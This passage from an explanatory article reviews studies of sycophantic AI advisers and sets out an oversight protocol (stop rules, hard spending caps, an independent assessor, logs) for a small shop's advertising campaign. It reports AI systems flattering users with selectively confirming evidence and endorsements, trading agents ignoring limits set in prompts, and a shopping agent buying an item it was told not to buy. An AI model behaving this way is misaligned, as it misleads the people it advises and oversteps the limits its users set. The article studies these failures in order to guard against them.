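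Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including the AI's air of authority and the restraining effect of group discussion, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. It also had no participants who reconsidered their forecasts alone, so some of the difference between the two groups may come from discussion with peers rather than from ChatGPT.

### How selected evidence raises confidence

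*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that even a perfectly logical person, who always follows Bayes' rule, can become overconfident. Overconfidence therefore doesn't always come from people hearing only what they want to hear.

People who repeatedly update on evidence from the world move towards the truth. But if an assistant picks evidence to fit a person's current guess, and the person treats it as an ordinary sample, each new item makes the guess look better whether or not it is right. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many users, such evidence leaves the share of people holding each belief unchanged. But each person becomes more certain of whatever they happened to guess.

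Suppose a sound campaign has a good week 60% of the time and a failing campaign has one 40% of the time. The shop's owner thinks there is a 40% chance that the campaign is sound and asks the assistant for signs that it is working. The assistant reports three good weeks. If those weeks had been picked at random, they would raise the chance that the campaign is sound to 69%.

The assistant reported three good weeks accurately, but it had 12 weeks to choose from. A failing campaign has at least three good weeks out of 12 about 92% of the time, and a sound one almost always does. Learning only that three good weeks exist should therefore raise the chance that the campaign is sound from 40% to about 42%. An owner who needs more than 50% to justify spending would stop at 42%, but would continue on the higher figure that comes from treating the three weeks as a random sample. The owner can avoid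 this error by asking about all 12 weeks.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "each number goes up by two". The chatbot then gave two more sequences, one at a time, and after each one participants stated their guess and how confident they were.

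A sequence such as 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it doesn't help someone who has guessed too narrowly, but one such as 2-8-14 shows them that their guess is wrong. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
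| Told to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers from a list | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Participants found the rule about as rarely with ordinary GPT-5.1 as with the version told to confirm their guesses. Those who saw random sequences found it five times as often and lost a lot of confidence, as people should when they discover that their first idea was wrong.

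The experiment took about five minutes, and participants had nothing at stake. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including the difference between confirming and contradicting a guess (8.4% against 14.1%). More people dropped out of the random group than the confirming group, with 16% and 2% respectively giving no final confidence rating.

The result also doesn't prove that training on people's approval was to blame. Batista and Griffiths point out that a model may take a request for help as a request to check the user's idea, and so look for examples that fit. Whatever the cause, an owner who asks "is my campaign recovering?" may get evidence that fits a recovery, just as 8-10-12 fits the user's guess.

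### Conviction after one conversation

An agreeable assistant also makes people surer of themselves about their own conduct, which they care about more than number sequences. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

That figure appears to be an average of three gaps in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people's rate was 39% and the gap was 48 points, which would put the models at about 87%. On Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, they endorsed the action 47% of the time.

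Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with an assistant that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Users of the endorsing assistant then rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been than users of the disapproving one. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

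In another of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much. The reply had more influence on participants who considered the adviser objective.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no group that received neither, so we can't tell how much the endorsing assistant raised people's conviction and how much the disapproving one lowered it. Cheng and colleagues also studied quarrels, so applying their result to business spending is an inference. It is plausible because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and an adviser on a campaign could similarly leave out the case for stopping. But a business owner has sales figures to check, unlike someone in a quarrel, and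 may be harder to reassure when the bank balance falls every week.

### One-sided advice that still helped

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the missing comparison with people who had no AI, and the results were much more encouraging. Each of their 1,510 American participants worked through ten of 30 decision problems, which included dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, allocating a budget and forecasting a company's earnings.

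For each problem, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or talked for about three minutes with an assistant based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In some conversations the assistant behaved much like a consumer chatbot, and in others the researchers had told it to help people feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary assistant was one-sided, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people ended up further from their leaning than they would have been without the assistant. Among people who had leaned in opposite directions, the conversations narrowed the gap between final choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. On problems with a correct answer, they also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. These effects are modest, but 82% of the 249 specialists Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed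 had predicted that the gap would widen.

This is probably because people already know most of the arguments for what they want to do. An owner who leans towards continuing has already thought of the new photographs and the holiday season. If a reply gives six reasons to continue and four to stop, the owner may already know all six but learn a good deal from the four.

Extra sycophancy removed most of the benefit. When the assistant was told to build confidence, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and people made about the same choices as they would have alone. It also made people more certain than the ordinary assistant did and reduced their errors by less, though the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. Batista and Griffiths's mechanism seems to be at work here too, in a weaker form.

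Participants rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable. But Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted endorsement more than disapproval, and other users gave a more accurate assistant lower ratings. People may therefore like moderate agreement but tire of too much.

The shop owner is in a harder position than these participants. The opening message summarised each problem's full description for the assistant, so participants could not leave out a fact such as a competitor's price cut. They had also spent nothing on the option they favoured. A test closer to the owner's case would let people run a small campaign for a few weeks, have them describe it to an assistant in their own words, and see who kept spending.

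### Business owners in Kenya

Outside the laboratory, a person usually gets several suggestions and has to choose which to carry out. Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied this situation in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as food stalls, farms and clothes shops. They gave 322 of them, chosen at random, a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received links to business training guides.

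The adviser had no clear effect on average revenue and profit over the following months. But among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Owners who had been doing better than the median may have gained over 15% from having the adviser.

The weaker owners' loss is better established than the stronger owners' gain. In the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, the p-values corrected for the number of comparisons are 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. The owners reported their own revenue and profit in surveys. The last survey came less than three months after most owners had received access, so the trial can't show whether a change that lost money in October paid off the following year.

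Both groups asked similar questions. The median owner sent eight or nine messages and received 15 suggestions, whether the business had been strong or weak. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) reports that everyone received generic ideas, such as lowering prices or investing in advertising, alongside more specific ones. Owners of weaker businesses were more likely to act on the generic ideas. The stronger performers picked changes that suited their business. For example, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

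Following generic advice to cut prices can be expensive. If the shop in the earlier examples sells its product for $100 and has $50 left after the cost of the goods, a 10% discount leaves $40, and the shop has to sell 25% more to earn the same amount. If the owner also spends $67 on advertising per sale, the loss per sale rises from $17 to $27 unless the discount reduces the advertising needed to win each customer.

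However, the amount of discounting and advertising can't be the whole explanation. The appendix reports how many owners mentioned either when describing changes to their business.

| Owners before the trial | Mentioned discounts or advertising, without the adviser | With the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | 41% | 53% |
| Above the median | 55% | 50% |

Weaker owners who had the adviser mentioned discounts and advertising about as often as stronger owners who didn't have it. If discounts and advertising were harmful in themselves, the stronger owners should have suffered too. Perhaps the stronger owners knew which product to discount or which customers an advertisement would reach, but the data don't show this directly. A February 2024 draft attributed the weaker owners' loss to their asking for help with harder problems, but the published version does not.

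It is also unclear how much flattery contributed to the trial's results. "Invest in advertising" is poor advice for a shop that loses money on every advertised sale, but an assistant could give it to anyone without trying to please them. The trial does show that people in charge of a decision don't always catch bad advice, even though the researchers told users at the start that the adviser could be wrong and that they should think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

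### Who gains from advice

The Kenyan result conflicts with the results of most experiments on AI at work. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, describes a growing number of experiments in which less skilled people benefit most, including studies of customer support, professional writing and consulting. In one of the newest, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults with different levels of education a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant.

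The difference probably comes from the kind of task. A weak writer who asks for a polite email can send the assistant's version almost unchanged and do better than before. A weak manager who asks how to earn more gets five suggestions, some of which would lose money in that business, and lacks the skill to tell which ones to reject. If so, the people least able to filter advice are the most likely to be harmed by an open-ended adviser, and also the most likely to be helped by one that does a well-defined job.

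Conlon and Schwardmann's data fit this fairly well. The problems in their study were well defined, and the conversations seemed to move people more when they had first misunderstood the problem, although that difference could be due to chance. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their initial leaning than others did, so experience may help users find the useful part of a flattering reply.

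An owner could apply the same distinction by replacing an open question with a narrow one. Asking the adviser "How do I save this campaign?" is likely to produce a list that the owner then has to filter. The owner could instead ask, "If each sale costs me $67 and brings in $50 of margin, how far must the cost per sale fall for another $4,000 of spending to break even?" That question has one answer, which the owner can check.

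Even professionals can find it difficult to filter out an AI's bad advice. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (Lu, Zhao and Zheng, 2026) reviews 112 articles on how such tools affect entrepreneurs. In one study it describes, when professionals questioned an AI's answer, the AI defended it and argued harder as they pushed back. Elsewhere models have tended to give in to objections, so an owner can't judge whether an answer is right by whether the AI sticks to it. In another study, on problem-solving, people accepted more than half of the AI's incorrect answers.

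The review also describes benefits. AI evaluations of start-ups' business plans partly agreed with those of experienced investors, and in a 2026 study such evaluations distinguished ventures that went on to raise money from those that did not. Raising money doesn't mean a venture will be profitable, but a founder with no access to investors could still learn something from such an evaluation. Lu and colleagues warn that these detailed, confident answers can look more objective than they are, and that founders may then skip the customer interviews or market tests that would have exposed a mistake.

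*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026), a working paper, reports a field experiment with 515 high-growth start-ups. The researchers showed some of the firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the rest, those firms found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue.

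The trial didn't test whether founders should follow an AI's recommendations, and a few very successful firms can strongly affect average revenue among start-ups. Still, its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that using AI mostly leads businesses to make worse decisions. High-growth start-ups may also be more like the stronger half of the Kenyan sample than the weaker half, in which case the two results agree.

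*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a plan to give half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala a customised AI mentor and track the group's business practices and results over several surveys. Comparing owners who were struggling beforehand with those who were not could help show whether the split found in Kenya happens again.

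## Human oversight of advice to continue or stop

American policymakers are quickly making a "human in the loop" their default safeguard for AI in government, according to Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. For an AI adviser on spending, this means that a person approves its recommendation before any money is spent. The safeguard adds little in the shop's case because that person is the owner, who wrote the plan, hopes it will work and is the person the assistant is inclined to please. If the assistant recommended spending another $4,000 because the owner sounded hopeful, the owner's approval does not guard against that.

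A reviewer can catch the mistake only if they have no attachment to the plan, can see all the figures and have the power to stop the spending. An owner working alone is attached to the plan, while a friend who hears about the campaign over dinner can't see all the figures or stop the spending. The owner can arrange for what is missing, but mostly before the campaign has lost any money.

### Before launch: a written stop rule

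A usable stop rule includes a measure, a threshold, a minimum amount of data and a date, as in "Once we have spent $2,000, or on 30 June if that comes first, stop if each new customer has cost more than $60." The rule "Stop if it isn't working by summer" includes only a date.

The minimum amount of data helps keep good campaigns from being stopped because of bad luck. Suppose a good campaign spends an average of $40 per sale and a failing one $67, and the owner checks once whether the cost per sale is above $60.

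| Spending before the check | Chance of stopping a sound campaign | Chance of stopping a failing one |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 27% | 65% |
| $600 | 7% | 59% |
| $2,000 | under 1% | 74% |

The middle figure in the last column dips because sales come in whole numbers. An owner who checks at $200 will stop more than a quarter of sound campaigns, and one who checks every day from the start will stop even more, because each check is another chance to mistake bad luck for a bad campaign. The date is needed because a campaign that spends slowly might take months to reach $2,000.

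Who writes a stopping rule seems to matter a great deal. For *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) had senior executives decide whether to continue a failing product launch, and found a strong bias towards continuing. They then tested five remedies. Neither better information nor a rule that the executives had set for themselves at launch helped much. Committing in advance to a rule that was already fixed worked much better, and bringing in a new decision-maker for the stop decision worked marginally better still, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

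*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that some executives ignored the rules they had written for themselves, which may be why those rules failed.

A stop rule can encourage people to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 123 MBA students a case about a company whose new emission valve had 23.75% of its market after two years and was losing share. Some students read that the share had to be at least 25%, and the others read the same case without that minimum. Of those given the minimum, 72.6% chose to continue, compared with 50.8% of the others.

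This is odd, because the valve had missed the floor. Liang's explanation is that people start treating the floor as the goal, so a product that just misses it looks nearly successful. The shop owner could make the same mistake. If the rule requires 34 sales from the first $2,000, then 32 will seem close to success, although the campaign needs 40 to break even.

In a second experiment the floor was 10% and the valve's share was 9.5%. The gap was similar (60% against 42.9%) but could more easily be due to chance. The test statistics also fit 94 participants, although 121 should have remained, so this experiment deserves less weight.

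Liang's students could ignore the floor. I read the result less as an argument against stop rules than as an argument against leaving the final decision to someone who wants to continue. It is safer if the advertising stops by default and the owner has to restart it.

### During the campaign: limits outside the model

The simplest way to make spending stop by default is a cap in the advertising account, or a prepaid card with $2,000 on it. The equivalent for a share is a stop-loss order at a broker. An instruction in a prompt is much weaker, since trading agents have ignored limits set in prompts.

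In *For Agentic Advertising To Work*, an AdExchanger column with ties to the advertising-software company Fluency, Eric Picard argues that a language model can help a buyer work out what they want, but conventional software should carry it out. He would have people decide beforehand what the software may do alone and what needs approval. The model must have no way to bypass those limits silently. For the shop, this means giving any agent a login that can't raise the cap.

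A total cap of $2,000 is not quite enough. If an agent sets the daily budget at $1,000 instead of $100 on a Friday evening, it can spend the full amount by Monday. A separate daily limit of $150 would hold the weekend's spending to about $300.

Fear of exactly this mistake ended one company's trial. In Digiday's *‘We got scared’*, an anonymous advertising-technology executive describes an agent, built on the now very old GPT-4, that read customers' orders, set up their campaigns and launched them. It spent a few thousand dollars in one go. The company shut it down after two days, worried that it might add a zero or go wrong over a weekend. The agent had not done either, and the executive says it worked. A hard daily cap would have dealt with both fears, though not with an agent that buys the wrong advertisements within its cap. (The customers did not know about the trial, but the company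 would have covered any overspending.)

Requiring human approval above a set sum is a useful addition, but the limit has to apply to the week's total. Otherwise, an agent that needs approval for any increase over $100 could make six increases of $50 without it. A person who gets 40 requests a day will soon approve them without reading, so the owner should set the sum high enough that a request is unusual. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports an interview in which Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies such policies, similarly says that human overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to review.

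### At review: someone who did not start the project

Bringing in a new decision-maker did slightly better than any other remedy in the 1997 experiments. Liang's results partly support this finding. Without a floor, 35.5% of students who had taken over someone else's valve chose to continue, compared with 66.7% of those who had launched it. With the floor, this difference largely disappeared (68.8% against 76.7%). Biyalogorsky and colleagues also cite a 2002 study of real commercial lending decisions in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but didn't eliminate it.

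Their own experiment suggests what kind of newcomer to look for. Participants read about a new product. Some made the launch decision, while others learned that the company had made it. They then received bad news. The expected returns given in the case showed that stopping was the right choice, but 68 of the 130 participants continued.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues also measured what participants believed about the product before and after the bad news. Once they allowed for those beliefs, having made the launch decision no longer had a clear effect. People who liked the product at the outset gave the bad news too little weight, whether or not they had launched it. This was one laboratory study, and all its participants had some contact with the original decision. If the finding holds, a business partner who has heard about the campaign for months is a poor choice to assess it, even if the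 campaign wasn't their idea. The owner would do better to ask someone who has no opinion yet, and to show that person the sales record rather than the pitch.

An owner who has nobody to ask can still frame the first investment as a real option, which is a small payment for the right to decide later, once a particular event has shown how things stand. When Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented an initial investment this way in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, the people who made it took later bad news more seriously and escalated less, so keeping the same decision-maker was better than replacing them. The shop's owner would describe the first $2,000 as the price of finding out whether a sale costs less than $50, rather than as "the start of our spring campaign".

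### Why the assessor should see the figures first

An assessor who begins with the AI's recommendation may accept it without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias. The cost can be large. In the earlier example, the flattering adviser recommends continuing 95% of sound campaigns and 70% of failing ones, 40% of campaigns are sound, and the next $4,000 will gain or lose $1,000. The assessor, working alone, would continue 80% of the sound campaigns and 30% of the failing ones.

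| How the owner decides | Average result |
|---|---|
| Follows the adviser | −$40 |
| Follows the assessor | +$140 |
| Continues only if both say so, and the assessor judges first | +$178 |
| Continues only if both say so, but the assessor reads the AI's answer first and simply adopts it half the time | +$69 |

The rates are invented, and the third row is based on the assumption that the adviser and the assessor make unrelated mistakes. Still, the last row shows how a competent person can make worse decisions with an AI than alone.

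In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. That shortfall was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing between set options, such as whether to continue or stop. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

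The result of combining people with an AI depended heavily on which was better alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, an AI 73% and the two together 69%. When the same researchers tested the classification of bird pictures, people were right 81% of the time, an AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

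Nobody knows whether a model or a person is the better judge of a small advertising campaign. Models have ranked new ventures better than investors did, but a shop owner knows about local events, such as a competitor's price cut, that may be missing from the model's data. Splitting the work makes sense, with the AI doing the arithmetic and a person supplying and checking the facts, but the evidence for this is thin. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. All the experiments date from before July 2023, so few can have used anything like a current assistant.

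Humans and AI can also do very well together when neither reviews the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses in more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses beat doctors alone and AI alone because the two made different kinds of mistakes. Two assistants built on the same model would lack that advantage, and in one experiment a pair of AI peers escalated almost every time.

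The assessor should write down a forecast from the figures before reading the adviser's forecast, then explain any large difference between the two. If the assessor forecasts 60 sales and the adviser forecasts 100, the assessor should look for the information or assumptions that would account for the other 40.

### Who may change a rule

A stricter rule will stop more sound campaigns. If, at the $2,000 check, the shop lowers its ceiling from $60 a sale to the break-even price of $50, it catches 95% of failing campaigns instead of 74%, but it also stops about 6% of sound ones instead of fewer than 1%. If half of the campaigns are sound and the owner makes a second check later, the two ceilings do about equally well, so I don't think there is a strong case for either.

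Statistical bad luck is only one reason to make an exception to a stop rule. The website may have failed to record a week of sales, or the product may sell mainly in December. But an owner can always find a reason, and an assistant will readily help write it up. An investor who moves a stop-loss order from $90 to $85 when the share reaches $91 no longer has a stop rule.

I suggest letting the owner stop early or tighten the rule at any time without permission, but requiring them to persuade the assessor in writing before loosening it. The owner should present a fact they did not know when they agreed the rule and estimate how much it changes the numbers. "The tracking code was broken from 3 to 9 March" would qualify as a new fact, but "The platform's algorithm is still learning" would not, because everyone knew at the start that it would have to learn. Each exception should also be limited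 to a stated sum and have a new threshold, so that granting it cannot reopen the whole budget.

The measure needs the same protection as the threshold. An owner who wants to start counting repeat purchases halfway through a campaign may well be right, but they should either save the new measure for the next campaign or show that repeat purchases have already happened.

### Afterwards: keeping score

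People will probably forget what the adviser said within a few months, so a log should record the exact question, the figures supplied with it, the recommendation, a numerical forecast, what the owner did and what happened. The question's wording matters because a reviewer may find that every "continue" followed a question phrased hopefully.

Counting "stop" recommendations can help distinguish a flattering adviser from a discerning one. If 40% of campaigns are sound, the flattering adviser would say "stop" in about two of ten campaigns, and the discerning one from the same example in about five. The chance of two or fewer "stop" recommendations in ten is 68% with the flattering adviser and only 4% with the discerning one. The count isn't enough by itself, because an adviser that rarely said "stop" would be right if nine of the ten campaigns were sound.

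When the owner doesn't spend the money, the log has no result to compare with the advice. The owner can partly solve this by asking the adviser each time to forecast sales from the next $500, then scoring the forecasts when the money is spent. If the adviser repeatedly predicts 12 sales and the campaign produces seven or eight, the adviser is over-optimistic, whatever it recommended.

A small shop might run only two campaigns a year, so its log would grow very slowly. It could instead test the adviser on old campaigns, showing it the records of each only up to the point where the owner had to decide. The adviser can't have read about these campaigns, and the owner already knows how they turned out.

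When an agent spends money, the records may not link the purchase to the user's instructions. In an example from Luitel (2026), *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of a valid order, the AI company has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to that particular task. Luitel wants each request to include a signed record of the task's limits, which the retailer would check at the moment of payment.

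Parts of this exist. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the limits a user approved, though it doesn't determine who bears a loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The American standards agency NIST has started with agents that work inside a single organisation. Meanwhile, the shop owner can at least give an agent its own login, so that the account's history shows which changes the agent made. The log should also include the owner's changes. The newsletter campaign's costs, for example, jumped after its human owner altered the sign-up form.

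### When oversight exists only on paper

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies. Green's main objection is that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies ask. Green argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for bad algorithms. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before it adopts an algorithm.

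The point about responsibility in government agencies also applies to a shop's decision to spend $4,000, though a decision that small doesn't need a public hearing. When a platform's assistant suggests a larger budget and the owner clicks "approve", the decision is formally the owner's, even if they had little information to base it on.

The human check also needs evidence that it works. The owner could include an old losing campaign, with the names and dates changed, among those the assessor reviews. An assessor who approves it is not protecting the budget. A few such tests would prove little statistically, but most people who rely on a human check have never run one.

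### What advertisers do

Many advertising companies have decided not to let language models make buying decisions. In early 2026, Digiday's *'Intentionally being cautious'* found executives using them instead to plan, set up and report on campaigns. QuantumPath's software cuts two-hour jobs to ten minutes, yet its chief executive, Jeffrey Hirsch, said the company wanted to automate "the workflow, not the buying decisions." Yahoo's buying platform uses language models in its dashboards but older kinds of machine learning for bids.

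One objection to using AI agents in ad auctions is that auctions need fast, repeatable decisions, which language models are bad at making. Tom Swierczewski of the agency Goodway Group worries more that an agent would take the data at face value, including its familiar attribution errors. Digiday adds that some of the resistance is self-preservation, since the people objecting would lose their jobs.

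Campaigns described as "agentic" can still involve a good deal of human control. The agency Butler/Till used an agent built on Claude to turn a written brief into a media plan, and systems from the advertising company PubMatic matched the plan to available advertising space. Butler/Till's staff reviewed and approved the final settings before launch, although the companies presented the process as agentic from end to end.

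Others have gone further, including Kuaishou with its bidding system and Meta, which has opened advertising accounts to outside agents. The January interviews may therefore understate how much money agents control. As far as I can tell, though, companies that let a model work with a large budget mostly pass its decisions through ordinary software before spending the money.

### What the law requires

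The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the systems. Under Article 26, organisations using such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The shop owner most lacks independence from the project, which neither article requires of an overseer.

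These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards had appeared by then.

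Advice about a campaign or a share probably won't fall under Article 14 even then. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the Annex III list as exhaustive. In finance, the list covers judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not advertising budgets or investment recommendations. A bank's system for deciding whether the shop owner personally deserves a loan would be high-risk, but the assistant that told the owner to spend the loan on advertising would not. Under the draft, a listed system stays high-risk even if a human reviewer is added.

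Investment advice has its own rules, which mostly bind firms. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in May 2024 that firms using AI to serve retail investors must still act in their clients' best interests. In June 2024 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, reminded its members that its rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. These rules protect somebody who asks a general chatbot about a falling share much less, because there may be no regulated firm involved. In March 2025 the European authority warned investors about relying on public AI tools.

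### A protocol for a $10,000 campaign

No law provides the shop with an overseer, so the owner has to arrange one. Suppose the owner asks an accountant to act as assessor. Each sale still leaves $50 after the cost of the goods, and the campaign starts on 1 March at $100 a day.

| When | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| February | Assessor, knowing the $50 margin but not the pitch | Stop at $2,000 with fewer than 34 sales, or at $5,000 with fewer than 100 |
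| February | Owner | Caps the account at $2,000 in total and $100 a day, with no agent able to change either |
| 1–20 March | Owner, or an agent within the caps | Which advertisements to run, and to whom |
| 27 March | Assessor | Counts sales to new customers in the shop's own records and applies the rule |
| 27 March, if the campaign passes | Assessor and owner, who must both agree | After the assessor's forecast and then the AI adviser's, whether to raise the cap to $5,000 |
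| 3 May | The same people, in the same order | Whether to release the last $5,000 |
| July | Owner and assessor | Score every forecast in the log |

The first threshold works out to about $60 a sale, which leaves some room for a slow start, and the second to exactly $50. Each count takes place a week after spending ends so that late orders can arrive. A shop whose customers take a month to decide should wait longer.

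Suppose the campaign pays $67 for each sale. On 27 March the assessor counts 30 sales, and the campaign ends. The AI adviser may suggest new photographs and another month of advertising. That suggestion is logged, but the account has already stopped spending.

The owner then discovers that the checkout page did not work on phones until 10 March. Because this is a new, dated fact, the assessor allows another $500, on condition that it brings at least ten sales. If it brings fewer, the owner loses at most $500 more.

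A campaign with a true cost of $67 a sale would lose about $700 on average under these rules, compared with $2,500 if the owner spent the whole budget. A campaign with a true cost of $40 a sale would lose only about $20 of its expected $2,500 gain, because the rules would rarely stop it by mistake.

Those figures assume that the advertising caused every sale. If a third of the buyers would have bought anyway, the $40 campaign will pass both checks and still lose about $1,700. Counting only new customers reduces this error a little. The two weeks without advertising also provide a crude test, though late orders make it less reliable. If sales to new customers hardly fall in those weeks, the assessor should doubt the count of sales credited to advertising before anyone raises the cap.
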